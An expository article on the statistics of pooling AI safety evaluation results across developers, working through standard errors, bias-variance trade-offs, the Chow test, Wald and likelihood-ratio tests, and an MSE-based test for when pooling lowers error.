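# Whether to Pool Safety Evaluation Results Across AI Developers: Homogeneity Tests Without Sharing Raw Data

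## Why developers might combine evaluation results

Companies that build AI models test them for unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for a weapon or deceiving a user. Many of these tests are too small to give more than a rough estimate of how often the behaviour occurs. Several companies can address this by pooling their results and estimating shared quantities from the larger set. Pooled estimates are misleading, however, unless the models and tests behind the results are sufficiently alike. Statisticians use homogeneity tests to judge from the data whether separate sources are alike. Some homogeneity tests need only a few summary figures from each company, so the companies don't have to share their prompts or their models' responses.

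A developer is a company that trains and tests AI models. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* is a convenient source for the vocabulary of testing, which is fairly settled. A task is one test with defined inputs and success criteria, and each attempt at it is a trial. An evaluation suite is a collection of tasks that test a particular behaviour or ability. A grader decides whether a response passes; it can be code, another model working from a written rubric, or a person. The failure rate is the share of trials in which the model shows the unwanted behaviour.

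### Two developers with 100 prompts each

Suppose that developers A and B each run 100 prompts that try to coax a model into harmful advice, and that each one's grader marks 10 responses as failures. Both observe a failure rate of 10%. Neither cares much about those particular 100 prompts. What they want to know is how often the model would fail on all prompts of that kind, and statisticians call this true quantity the estimand. Another 100 prompts might well have produced 8 failures, or 13. The standard error is the typical size of that chance variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for pass-or-fail results, where p is the observed rate and n the number of prompts:

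standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.10 × 0.90/100) = 0.03

If a model fails 10 of a developer's 100 test prompts, the standard error of its estimated failure rate is 3 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from about 4% to 16%, so the developer cannot tell whether the model fails one time in twenty or one time in seven. With 200 comparable prompts and 20 failures, the standard error would fall to 2.1 points and the interval would run from about 6% to 14%. The gain is modest because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of prompts. Reducing it to 1 point would take 900 prompts, or nine developers with 100 prompts each.

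The 3-point figure slightly understates the uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true rates and found that, at 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. When no prompt produces a failure, the formula wrongly gives a standard error of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which still works when the failure rate is near zero. For 10 failures in 100, the Wilson interval runs from 5.5% to 17.4%.

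A developer could write more prompts instead of pooling results, but the main obstacle is cost. Bowyer and colleagues report that specialised benchmarks often have tens to hundreds of examples per task, and they cite a legal dataset of 510 annotated contracts that was estimated to cost about $2 million. Solving a single task in some benchmarks can use hundreds of dollars of computing, according to Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025). Their statistical framework, *HiBayES*, from the UK AI Security Institute, was designed partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Anthropic advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 tasks; with 30 tasks and a 10% failure rate, the standard error is 5.5 percentage points. Most of these examples concern ability or product quality, and there is less evidence on the size of developers' safety suites. A developer with thousands of cheap, automatically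 graded prompts has little reason to pool.

Putting the same prompt to the model several times takes less work than writing new ones, but it only averages out the randomness in the model's responses, not the variation between prompts. In an example where difficulty ranges evenly from trivial to impossible, Miller calculates that repetition can remove at most two thirds of the variance. Near-duplicate prompts have a similar weakness. On DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, the standard error that accounts for this grouping was about three times the one that ignores it. Another developer's prompts add variety that repetition cannot, because different people wrote them with different scenarios in mind. For the same reason, it is doubtful whether the two sets of results should be combined.

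### What goes wrong when the true rates differ

Suppose A's model truly fails on 5% of such prompts and B's on 15%. If both developers run the same number of prompts, the pooled estimate will centre on 10% however many they run, which is 5 percentage points off for each model. Statisticians call this systematic error bias. Variance measures the scatter due to chance and is the square of the standard error. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared distance of an estimate from the truth, and it equals variance plus squared bias. Pooling lowers the variance but may add bias, so it reduces the MSE only when the drop in variance is larger than the squared bias it adds.

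For 100 prompts each, the arithmetic comes out as follows. The typical error is the square root of the MSE, in percentage points.

| True failure rates of A and B | Typical error, A alone | Typical error, B alone | Typical error, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 9% and 11% | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| 5% and 15% | 2.2 | 3.6 | 5.4 |

When the two models' failure rates are 9% and 11%, both developers gain from pooling even though the rates differ. At 5% and 15%, both lose. Pooling makes A's model look worse than it is. It also makes B's model look safer than it is, which is the greater safety concern. If the two developers had agreed to hold back any model that fails on more than 12% of prompts, B's model would probably pass on the pooled figure.

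Neither developer knows the true failure rates, which could differ even though both developers counted 10 failures. By Miller's formula for two independent results, the standard error of the difference is √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points, so identical counts are compatible with true rates as much as 8 points apart.

### An evaluation as a regression

In this example, A and B have trained different models, which have no particular reason to fail equally often. A common failure rate is most plausible when both developers test the same model, as happened when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot exercise. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites this exercise in its survey of ways for developers to cooperate. More often, it makes sense to pool a pattern, such as how much more often models fail in Swahili than in English, or late in a conversation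 than at its start.

Regression is the standard tool for estimating such patterns. It relates an outcome to features of each trial, also called predictors. In a safety evaluation, the outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the features might be the harm category, the language and the number of turns in the conversation. A coefficient is the change in the outcome when one feature changes and the others stay the same.

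Because the outcome has only two values, analysts usually choose logistic regression. Luettgau and colleagues write a pass-or-fail evaluation in this form. With failures in place of successes, and three features chosen for illustration, their equation becomes:

log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) = β₀ + β₁ × cyberᵢ + β₂ × Swahiliᵢ + β₃ × turnsᵢ

Here pᵢ is the chance of failure on trial i, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of failure. Using log odds keeps every predicted chance between 0% and 100%. The intercept β₀ sets the baseline, and the other βs are the coefficients of the features. If β₂ is 0.8, switching from English to Swahili multiplies the odds of failure by about 2.2, which raises a 5% chance of failure to 10.5% and a 20% chance to 36%.

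Linear regression models pᵢ directly, so a coefficient of 0.055 means 5.5 percentage points, whatever the baseline. It fits pass-or-fail data less well because it can predict negative failure rates, and because its textbook form assumes noise of constant size, whereas the noise in a pass-or-fail result depends on the failure rate. But its algebra is much simpler, and the theory of when to pool developed around it. A linear regression with no features has only an intercept, which is the failure rate, so the 100-prompt example is its simplest case.

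Estimating a coefficient takes more data than estimating an overall rate. If 50 of A's prompts are in English, with 3 failures, and 50 are in Swahili, with 7, the estimated effect of language is 8 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.9, about twice that of the overall failure rate. A developer can therefore have a tolerable estimate of how often its model fails but almost no idea which kinds of prompts cause the failures. Using other developers' results is most tempting in this situation.

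### A method from small medical studies

A medical study large enough for its main question is often too small for the subtler questions that come up along the way. *When can Multi-Site Datasets be Pooled for Regression?* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem in Alzheimer's research. The field had shifted to the early stages of the disease, where treatments are more likely to work but the statistical signal is weak and few existing studies have enough suitable participants. The researchers wanted to predict the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, from protein levels in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord. They had data on 318 people from a large Alzheimer's study and 156 from a centre in Wisconsin.

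Their answer was a test of whether the two sites' coefficients are close enough for pooling to lower the MSE. The method lets sites share some coefficients and keep others separate, so developers could pool the effect of language while each kept its own baseline. Each site supplies only summary statistics computed from its raw data, such as its coefficient estimates, noise level and sample size, so developers do not have to exchange prompts, responses or trial-by-trial grades. In the example of the two failure rates, the summary is the pair of numbers 10 and 100.

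AI developers are in a similar position. Each has a small sample and reasons not to hand it over. But applying the method to AI evaluations is an extrapolation. Zhou and colleagues proved their results for linear regression with normally distributed noise, whereas a safety failure is a yes-or-no event. Their samples also consist of people, while an evaluation suite consists of prompts that a developer's staff wrote or selected, often with their own model's known weaknesses in mind. Searches of preprints and the web in December 2026 found no published case of anyone using such a test to decide whether to pool safety results, although they did not cover every paper that cites Zhou and colleagues.

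The closest published uses of homogeneity tests have aims other than pooling. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) applies the Chow test, which checks whether two regressions have equal coefficients, to moral judgements by people and by language models. It compares a single regression for both groups with one that gives each group its own slope, to find out whether rewording a scenario shifts their judgements alike. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) is closer in subject. It records whether each model's response to each prompt is safe or unsafe, then uses a chi-squared test to check whether the models' failure rates differ. The rates differed sharply on privacy, bias and hallucination, but one comparison of six models showed no significant difference (p = 0.43). The paper used the test to compare models and did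 not treat the last result as grounds for pooling their data. Developers may soon have a practical occasion to pool results, since The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are planning a joint safety standards body.

### Equal, useful to pool, or comparable at all

When two developers ask whether their results "agree", they may have any of three questions in mind, and the answers can differ.

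Developers may want to know whether the true coefficients are equal, which is homogeneity in the strict sense. Exact equality is almost never true of two separately trained models, and a small test that detects no difference is weak evidence for it. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports two small samples of its own, in which the outcome of interest occurred in 25 of 30 trials and in 17 of 19. A test gave no evidence of a difference (p = 0.745), and the paper reports the pooled figure of 42 in 49. It rightly adds that pooling assumes the two sets of trials are exchangeable, which the test result does not establish.

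Or they may want to know whether pooling improves the estimate, which depends on the sample size as well as the gap between the coefficients. With true failure rates of 9% and 11% and 100 prompts each, pooling reduces the typical error of both developers. With the same two rates but 10,000 prompts each, a developer working alone has a typical error of about 0.3 percentage points, and pooling would raise it to 1.0, nearly all of it bias.

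Finally, they may be asking whether the two numbers measure the same thing. The results alone cannot answer this, because a worse model with a lenient grader and a better model with a strict one can both score 10%. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) shows how much results can depend on the grader. In its regression on 5,040 responses from six models, the model families appeared to react differently to how a prompt was framed. The main grader counted a response as harmful only if it supplied the harmful content. When the researchers regraded every response with a tool that also flags responses for touching on dangerous material, including some refusals, most of the differences between families disappeared.

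Two developers that use the same grader can still be estimating different quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on all the questions that might have been in it. According to NIST's summary of the publication, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. A developer that only wants the failure rate on its own 100 prompts learns nothing from another developer's results. Pooling makes sense only for estimating the rate across a wider population of prompts, and only if both developers' prompts come from something like the same population.

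## How the Chow test compares two regressions

The standard test for equal coefficients comes from economics, where researchers often need to know whether a regression fitted to old data still holds for new data. Chow (1960) set out the tests for this problem in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*. Students found his paper hard, according to the encyclopedia entry *Chow Test*, and the method became popular only after Fisher (1970), in an expository note with the same title as Chow's paper, showed that it was a case of the ordinary F test.

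Economists mostly use the Chow test to look for a change at some date, which they may have to guess. SAS's *The MODEL Procedure*, a software manual, includes an artificial series of 100 points with a jump at point 50. The test statistic is 101 when the analyst splits the series at the jump and 13 when the split is ten points too early. Comparing two developers doesn't require guessing where to split the data, because each trial belongs to the developer that ran it.

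### From three fits to one statistic

Suppose developers A and B each run 30 trials, and their graders score the harm in each response from 0 to 10 instead of marking it pass or fail. Both want to explain the score by the language of the prompt and the number of turns in the conversation. With the intercept, that makes three coefficients, so k = 3.

1. A fits the regression to its own 30 trials. The residual of a trial is the actual score minus the score that the regression predicts. A squares the residuals and adds them up, which gives S₁ = 40.
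2. B does the same with its own 30 trials and gets S₂ = 44.
3. Someone fits a single regression to all 60 trials, and the sum of squared residuals is S_C = 98.

Least squares chooses the coefficients that make the sum of squared residuals as small as possible. The separate fits have six coefficients to work with and the combined fit has three, so S_C can never be smaller than S₁ + S₂. Here it is larger by 98 − 84 = 14. Some increase would occur by chance even if the true coefficients were equal, and the F statistic compares the actual increase with what chance would produce:

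F = ((S_C − S₁ − S₂)/k) / ((S₁ + S₂)/(N₁ + N₂ − 2k))

F = (14/3) / (84/54) = 4.67/1.56 = 3.0

The numerator is the increase per coefficient. The denominator estimates the noise variance from the two separate fits, dividing by the 54 degrees of freedom left after estimating six coefficients from 60 trials. If the true coefficients are equal, the numerator and denominator estimate the same variance, so F tends to be near 1 and, under Chow's assumptions, exceeds 2.78 only 5% of the time. The observed F of 3.0 exceeds this critical value (p is about 0.04), so A and B reject the hypothesis that their coefficients are equal at the 5% level. The result is close to the threshold. If S_C had been 96, F would have been 2.6 and they would not have rejected the hypothesis.

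### The same test as one regression with interactions

A single regression on all 60 trials gives the same answer. Let g be 1 for B's trials and 0 for A's, and multiply each feature by g to make an extra feature, which statisticians call an interaction:

score = a + b × Swahili + c × turns + a′ × g + b′ × (g × Swahili) + c′ × (g × turns) + noise

For A's trials g is zero, so the coefficients are a, b and c. For B's trials the coefficients are a + a′, b + b′ and c + c′. The primed coefficients are therefore the differences between the developers, and the Chow test is the standard F test that all three are zero.

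William Gould of StataCorp, which makes the statistics program Stata, checked this in *Computing the Chow statistic*, using simulated data with groups of 100 and 80. The three sums of squares gave F = 5.006, and the regression with interactions gave 5.01 (p = 0.0024). The regression with interactions also gives a separate estimate and p-value for each difference. In Gould's data, one feature had clearly different effects in the two groups (p = 0.015), while the evidence of a difference was weaker for the other feature (p = 0.096) and for the intercept (p = 0.48). Estima, another maker of statistical software, notes that analysts need the version with interactions if they want to keep some coefficients common to all groups or to correct the standard errors.

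### The same test as a distance between coefficients

In both versions so far, someone has to hold all 60 trials. A third version avoids this. Write b₁ and b₂ for the lists of coefficients that A and B estimate separately, and Δ for the difference b₁ − b₂. Let X₁ be the table of A's features, with one row for each trial and one column for each coefficient (the intercept's column is all ones), and let X₂ be B's table. Then:

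S_C − S₁ − S₂ = Δ′ [(X₁′X₁)⁻¹ + (X₂′X₂)⁻¹]⁻¹ Δ

In this formula, a prime means that a table's rows and columns are swapped, so X₁′X₁ is a small k-by-k table of sums of products of A's features and contains no scores. Below, A₁ stands for X₁′X₁ and A₂ for X₂′X₂. The proof has four steps.

1. If A used some other coefficients b in place of its best ones, its sum of squares would be S₁ + (b − b₁)′A₁(b − b₁). There is no cross term, because least-squares residuals have no remaining linear relation to any feature. The same holds for B.
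2. The combined fit therefore looks for the b that minimises (b − b₁)′A₁(b − b₁) + (b − b₂)′A₂(b − b₂), and the minimum is exactly S_C − S₁ − S₂. It occurs at b_C = (A₁ + A₂)⁻¹(A₁b₁ + A₂b₂), a weighted average of the two estimates.
3. Subtraction gives b_C − b₁ = −(A₁ + A₂)⁻¹A₂Δ and b_C − b₂ = (A₁ + A₂)⁻¹A₁Δ.
4. Let H = (A₁⁻¹ + A₂⁻¹)⁻¹, which equals both A₁(A₁ + A₂)⁻¹A₂ and A₂(A₁ + A₂)⁻¹A₁. Putting step 3 into step 2 gives Δ′H(A₁ + A₂)⁻¹A₂Δ + Δ′H(A₁ + A₂)⁻¹A₁Δ, which adds up to Δ′HΔ.

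The teaching notes *Restricted LS* (2018) prove a more general result for any linear restriction on the coefficients, and the identity follows when the restriction is that the two lists of coefficients are equal. The identity is purely algebraic, so it requires no assumptions about the noise.

Suppose A sees 5 failures in 100 prompts, B sees 15 in 100, and the regression has only an intercept. Then S₁ = 4.75, S₂ = 12.75 and S_C = 18, so S_C exceeds S₁ + S₂ by 0.5. X′X is the number of prompts here, so the identity also gives 0.10²/(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.5.

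Now write s² for the noise variance in the bottom of the F statistic. Dividing the identity by k and s² gives:

F = Δ′ [s²(X₁′X₁)⁻¹ + s²(X₂′X₂)⁻¹]⁻¹ Δ / k

Each term s²(X′X)⁻¹ is a covariance matrix, which shows how uncertain a developer's coefficients are and how their errors vary together. F is the squared distance between the two sets of coefficients, measured in units of sampling error and divided by the number of coefficients, k. For a single coefficient, F is the squared difference between the two estimates divided by the squared standard error of that difference.

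The mix of prompts affects how much a given difference between developers raises F. Suppose a regression on language alone has 30 trials per developer and a noise variance of 1.56, and the estimated effect of Swahili differs by 1.5 points between A and B. If half of each developer's prompts are in Swahili, forcing the two effects to be equal adds 8.4 to the sum of squares, and F is 5.4. If only 3 of each developer's 30 prompts are in Swahili, it adds 3.0 and F is 2.0. The critical value is about 4.0 in both cases, so the test rejects equal effects only with the balanced suites.

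The right-hand side of the identity depends only on each developer's coefficients and its table X′X, so a federated Chow test is possible, in which the trials stay with the developers.

### Some of the coefficients, or more than two developers

Developers may expect their models to have different baselines and want to know only whether language has the same effect on both models. In that case they test b′ alone and let the other coefficients differ. Gould's *Chow tests* shows how this choice can change the result, using a regression of price on weight and fuel economy for 74 cars in two groups. A test of both slopes rejects equality (F = 5.61, p = 0.006), and so does a test that includes the intercept (F = 4.07, p = 0.010). But a test of fuel economy alone finds no significant difference (F = 0.83, p = 0.37). The tests disagree mainly because of weight, whose estimated coefficient is 3.5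 in one group and 0.05 in the other.

It is best to choose which coefficients to test before seeing the results, since a developer that tries many subsets will eventually find one that passes. Intercepts also need care because the difference between them is the difference in predicted results when every feature is zero, and no conversation has zero turns. If the developers instead measure turns relative to the average conversation, the estimated difference in intercepts changes but the slopes don't.

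With G developers, the combined fit imposes (G − 1)k equalities instead of k, and the F statistic becomes:

F = ((S_C − ΣS_g)/((G − 1)k)) / (ΣS_g/Σ(N_g − k))

Here Σ adds up the developers' own figures. Three developers with 30 trials each and k = 3 would have 6 equalities and 81 degrees of freedom for the noise. An example in Greene's textbook chapter *Functional Form, Difference in Differences, and Structural Change* compares wage regressions for 595 people across seven years. The F statistic is 15.0, against a critical value of 1.29. Greene notes that this decisive result does not show what changed from year to year. Three developers who reject equality would likewise have to compare individual coefficients, or pairs of developers, to find where they differ. Cochran's Q, which is common in medical research, extends the distance version to many groups.

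### When one developer has too few trials

A developer with two trials cannot estimate three coefficients. Chow's paper covers this case with a predictive test, which measures how badly the larger group's regression predicts the extra observations:

F = ((S_C − S₁)/N₂) / (S₁/(N₁ − k))

As the SAS manual explains, this follows from the ordinary formula. When N₂ is no larger than k, the small group's own regression fits its trials perfectly, so S₂ is zero and only the degrees of freedom need adjusting. Suppose A again has 30 trials and S₁ = 40, and B adds 2 trials that bring S_C to 52. Then F = (12/2)/(40/27) = 4.05. The 5% critical value with 2 and 27 degrees of freedom is 3.35, so B's two trials do not fit A's regression.

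*Dummy Variables and Predictive Tests for Structural Change* (Dufour, 1980) gives a convenient way to run the test. The analyst adds a feature for each extra trial, equal to 1 for that trial and 0 for all others. Each new feature makes the regression fit its trial exactly, so the remaining coefficients are the ones A would have estimated alone, and the new feature's coefficient is the error in predicting that trial. The predictive test checks whether every one of these errors has an expected value of zero, and the individual t statistics show which trials fit worst.

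This check can reject because of a few odd trials, not only because the coefficients differ. Dufour applied both of Chow's tests to an equation that relates US output to the money supply and government spending, and both rejected stability at the 5% level. But only two of the 28 quarters in the later period had clearly significant prediction errors, and without those quarters neither test rejected.

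The predictive test can also miss a real difference, because many different sets of three coefficients give identical predictions for two particular prompts. Rea (1978) discusses this problem in *Indeterminacy of the Chow Test When the Number of Observations is Insufficient*. Andrews (2003), in *End‐of‐Sample Instability Tests*, points out that the test is also valid only when the noise is normally distributed, independent and of constant size. Two pass-or-fail results from B fit these conditions poorly, and more trials from the larger developer don't help, since B still has too few for its errors to average out.

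### When the noise differs between developers

The ordinary test also assumes that both regressions have the same noise variance. Toyoda (1974), in *Use of the Chow Test under Heteroscedasticity*, concluded that when the variances differ, the test still works well if at least one sample is very large but can be very inaccurate if both are small.

The reassuring half of that conclusion does not hold in general. Suppose A has many thousands of trials, B has 30, and B's noise variance is ten times A's. The denominator of the F statistic then comes almost entirely from A's results, while nearly all the chance variation in the numerator comes from B's. If the two regressions have the same three coefficients, the test would reject equality about 85% of the time instead of 5%. If B's results were less noisy than A's, F would tend to be too small and the test would miss real differences.

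*Some Further Evidence on the Use of the Chow Test under Heteroskedasticity* (Schmidt and Sickles, 1977) replaced Toyoda's approximation with exact calculations for particular sets of features. *Bounds on the Effect of Heteroscedasticity on the Chow Test* (Giles and Lieberman, 1991) then gave limits on the correct critical value that hold for any features. For two groups of 30 and k = 3, the usual critical value is 2.775. If one group's noise variance is ten times the other's, the correct value could be anywhere from 0.48 to 5.8, depending on the features, so an F of 3.0 might or might not be significant. In the worked example, the estimated variances are 1.48 and 1.63, so unequal variance is of little concern.

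Unequal noise distorts the test more when the groups also differ in size. For groups of 40 and 10 with two coefficients, Giles and Lieberman calculate that a nominal 5% test could wrongly reject equal coefficients up to 51% of the time if the smaller group is ten times as noisy, but at most 9% if the larger group is ten times as noisy. These are worst cases over all possible features. When the groups are about the same size, the distortion is often slight. In Gould, *Pooling data and performing Chow tests in linear regression*, the residual standard deviation is 15.5 in a group of 74 and 6.9 in a group of 71. Weighting the observations to allow for this difference moves F only from 309 to 317.

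The variance of pass-or-fail results depends on the failure rate, and is about eight times as large at a rate of 20% as at 2%. Two models with identical coefficients and a similar mix of prompts will have similar variances. But developers who test only the slopes allow the baselines to differ, and different baselines will produce different variances.

The usual repair is a Wald test. Each developer estimates its own covariance matrix, V₁ or V₂, from its own noise, and the statistic is:

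W = Δ′ (V₁ + V₂)⁻¹ Δ

If the coefficients are equal, W follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom in large samples. The econometrics program EViews has no dedicated command for the test, but its manual page *Applications* shows how to compute it from the two groups' saved coefficients and covariance matrices. F and W can lead to opposite conclusions. Greene compares regressions of life expectancy for 30 OECD members, which are mostly rich countries, and 161 other countries. The F statistic is 0.64, below the critical value of 1.85, but W is 35.2, above its critical value of 19.7. The residual variance is about 13 times as large outside the OECD, so the F test overstated the noise in the smaller group.

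W is not always the right choice, however. Greene warns that the Wald test rejects equal coefficients too often in small and moderate samples, and the OECD regression estimates 11 coefficients from only 30 countries. In the developers' example, W would be about 9, with a p-value of about 0.03, compared with 0.04 from the F test. *Linear Model and Extensions* (Ding, 2024) describes another option, which is to keep the regression with interactions but use standard errors that allow the noise to vary from trial to trial. *Heteroskedasticity-robust tests for structural change* (MacKinnon, 1988) developed tests of this kind, but Giles and Lieberman call the tests' performance in finite samples rather mixed.

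### Related trials and pass-or-fail outcomes

Chow's test treats trials as independent, but ten rewordings of the same scenario or attempts at the same prompt are not. F depends on squared errors, so a threefold understatement of the standard error, like the one Miller found on DROP, would make F about nine times too large if it affected both developers. The remedy is to estimate V₁ and V₂ with a method that treats each group of related trials as a unit, and then use the Wald test.

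Adding V₁ and V₂ also assumes that the two developers' estimates are independent, which isn't true when both run the same prompts. A prompt that is unusually hard for both models pushes both estimates in the same direction, so its effect partly cancels out of the difference. Greene's wage example has a similar overlap, because the same people appear in every year. The Wald statistic is 1,479 when the seven years are treated as independent samples and 3,069 when the calculation allows for the overlap.

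For pass-or-fail outcomes, each developer can fit a logistic regression and put its coefficients and covariance matrix into the same formula for W. The formula needs only estimates that settle on the true values and have roughly normal errors as the sample grows, as logistic estimates do. A likelihood-ratio test is the closer counterpart of Chow's three fits. The log-likelihood ℓ measures how well a logistic regression fits, and the test compares the two separate fits with the combined one:

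LR = 2(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ − ℓ_C)

Like W, LR has a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom in large samples. With 5 failures in 100 for A and 15 in 100 for B, and only an intercept, LR is 5.8, W is 5.1, and Chow's F on the raw zeros and ones is 5.7. The critical values are 3.8 for LR and W and 3.9 for F, so all three tests reject equal failure rates. The tests diverge when failures are rare. If a developer has no failures, its estimated log odds are minus infinity and W can't be computed. LR can still be computed, but its chi-squared approximation is then rough.

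Whether an effect is the same for two models can also depend on whether the regression is logistic or linear. If Swahili multiplies the odds of failure by 2.2 for both models, their logistic coefficients are equal, but the linear coefficient is about 5.5 percentage points for a model with a 5% baseline and 16 for one with a 20% baseline. In Ding's simulated example of 1,000 observations, an interaction is highly significant for the raw outcome but disappears when he takes the logarithm of the outcome. Developers should therefore agree on the scale before they test, and choose the one on which they would want to share an effect.

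### Equality is not the same as a reason to pool

In *Chow tests*, Gould describes the Chow test as simply a test of whether the coefficients in one group equal those in another. He was answering a question about whether it is the right way to decide if data can be pooled, and he advised the reader to stop thinking of it in terms of pooling. Gould considers pooling, in his sense of the word, always legitimate, because a regression with a full set of interactions includes every group's data and still returns each group's own coefficients.

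Developers who want to pool usually mean something stronger, which is using a single set of coefficients for everyone. The F of 3.0 is evidence that A's and B's true coefficients differ, but it doesn't establish whether a shared set would have a lower MSE than their separate estimates.

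## When pooling lowers error although the coefficients differ

Pooling lowered the error for both A and B when their true failure rates were 9% and 11% and each had 100 prompts. For a single coefficient, such as an overall failure rate or the effect of Swahili prompts, a short calculation gives the largest difference at which pooling still helps.

### The break-even rule for one coefficient

Let b₁ and b₂ be the two developers' estimates, and v₁ and v₂ their variances. Let δ be the true difference, B's coefficient minus A's. The standard way to combine the estimates is precision weighting, which gives each one a weight proportional to one over its variance:

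pooled estimate = (v₂b₁ + v₁b₂)/(v₁ + v₂)

Suppose that each developer's estimate is right on average and that their errors are independent.

1. The variance of the pooled estimate is v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂). This is lower than v₁, the variance of A's own estimate, by v₁²/(v₁ + v₂).
2. B's result enters with weight v₁/(v₁ + v₂), so the pooled estimate misses A's true coefficient by δv₁/(v₁ + v₂) on average. The squared bias is δ²v₁²/(v₁ + v₂)².
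3. Pooling lowers A's MSE when the squared bias is smaller than the drop in variance. Dividing both by v₁²/(v₁ + v₂) leaves δ²/(v₁ + v₂) < 1, or δ² < v₁ + v₂.

The square root of v₁ + v₂ is the standard error of the difference between the two estimates, so pooling helps A exactly when the true difference is smaller than that standard error. By symmetry, the same condition applies to B. The derivation doesn't require normally distributed noise, so it applies to failure rates as well as to regression coefficients. It also holds if both developers run the same prompts and their errors are correlated, as long as the weights and the standard error account for the correlation.

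The ratio δ²/(v₁ + v₂) is the noncentrality, written λ. It measures the true difference in units of sampling error, and the break-even point is λ = 1. The size of the gain depends on who has more data:

reduction in A's MSE = (1 − λ) × v₁²/(v₁ + v₂)

For B, v₂² replaces v₁² in the formula. Suppose A has 100 prompts and B has 400, and their true failure rates are both near 10% but 2 percentage points apart. Pooling cuts A's typical error from 3.0 points to 2.1, but B's only from 1.5 to 1.4. Past the break-even point, the formula turns negative and pooling increases both developers' error, more so for the one with less data.

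If each developer runs 100 prompts and failure rates are near 10%, the break-even gap is 4.2 percentage points. With 1,000 prompts each, it is 1.3 points. If the true difference is 2 points, pooling therefore lowers error at 100 prompts each but not at 1,000.

The break-even gap is wider for coefficients that developers estimate imprecisely. In the earlier example, A estimated that Swahili prompts raise the failure rate by 8 points, with a standard error of 5.9. If B's standard error is the same, the break-even gap is 8.3 points. Pooling would then reduce error for both developers even if language had an effect of 8 points on one model and none on the other. The pooled estimate would still be poor, though better than the separate ones.

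Pooling can raise the MSE by more than it can lower it. When the two variances are equal, pooling can at best halve the MSE, and only if δ is zero. It cuts the MSE by 37.5% at half the break-even gap but raises it by 150% at twice the break-even gap, and the increase grows without limit as the gap widens.

The two developers have the same break-even point only under precision weighting. If the true rates are 8% for A and 12% for B, with 100 prompts each, precision weighting gives A's less noisy result more weight, and both developers' errors fall slightly. If they instead add up their failures and divide by 200, B's typical error falls from 3.2 points to 2.9, but A's rises from 2.7 to 2.9. However, precision weighting requires developers to estimate the variances, and one that happens to see few failures gets a small estimated variance and too much weight, which pulls the pooled failure rate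 down.

### A test for several coefficients

Developers don't know δ, so they can't apply the rule directly. Zhou and colleagues extend it to several coefficients and turn it into a hypothesis test. Their regression looks for the single list of coefficients β that minimises

S₁(β) + τ²S₂(β)

where S₁(β) and S₂(β) are the sums of squared residuals that β leaves in A's and B's trials, and τ² is the weight on B's trials. A is the reference developer, and the aim is to estimate A's coefficients. The variance of the result is smallest when τ = σ₁/σ₂, the ratio of the developers' noise levels. If B's trials are twice as noisy as A's, their squared residuals get a quarter of the weight.

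As before, let A₁ stand for X₁′X₁. Let A₂ now stand for τ²X₂′X₂, so that it includes the weight, and let H be (A₁⁻¹ + A₂⁻¹)⁻¹. With several coefficients, δ is the list of true differences. Lemma 2.2 of the paper compares the drop in variance from pooling with the bias that pooling adds, both summed over A's coefficients. For two developers it amounts to:

drop in variance = c × σ₁²

squared bias ≤ c × δ′Hδ

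The factor c is the sum of the diagonal entries of A₁⁻¹ − (A₁ + A₂)⁻¹, so it depends on the features and the weight but not on the coefficients. It appears in both lines and cancels, which gives Theorem 2.3. The theorem states that pooling lowers A's MSE whenever δ′Hδ is below σ₁². With several coefficients, the noncentrality λ is δ′Hδ/σ₁², so the condition is again λ < 1.

This is the break-even rule for one coefficient. With more than one, meeting it is sufficient but not necessary for pooling to lower error, because the second line is only an upper limit on the bias. Zhou and colleagues derive that limit from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which allows for the worst pattern of differences. With several coefficients, pooling can therefore lower error even when λ is above 1.

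The test statistic is Δ′HΔ/σ₁², where the estimated differences Δ replace δ and σ₁² is also estimated. It follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared normal variables whose means aren't all zero. The null hypothesis is that λ is at most 1, so the critical value comes from the distribution with λ = 1.

For two developers, the MSE test uses the Wald statistic W from the previous section. If their noise is equal, W is also k times Chow's F. The two tests therefore use the same calculation on the data and differ only in the null hypothesis. The Chow test compares the statistic with its distribution at λ = 0, and the MSE test compares it with its distribution at λ = 1.

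In the example with 30 trials per developer and three coefficients, F was 3.0, so the statistic is 3 × 3.0 = 9.0. With three degrees of freedom, the 5% critical value is 7.8 at λ = 0 and about 10.2 at λ = 1. A and B therefore reject the hypothesis that their coefficients are equal (p = 0.03) but not the hypothesis that pooling lowers the error (p = 0.08).

For a single coefficient, the critical value rises from 3.8 for the test of equality to 7.0 for the test of whether pooling lowers error. The two estimates must lie 2.65 standard errors apart to reject pooling, compared with 1.96 to reject equality. If A sees 5 failures in 100 prompts and B sees 15, W is 5.1, so the developers reject equality but not pooling. But if the true rates were 5% and 15%, pooling would make both estimates worse, so a failure to reject pooling is weak evidence that it helps.

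As more developers take part, the MSE test comes closer to the Chow test, because the limit on λ stays at 1 while the number of coefficient differences grows. With three developers and three coefficients each, there are six degrees of freedom, and the critical value is about 14.6 for the MSE test, against 12.6 for the Chow test.

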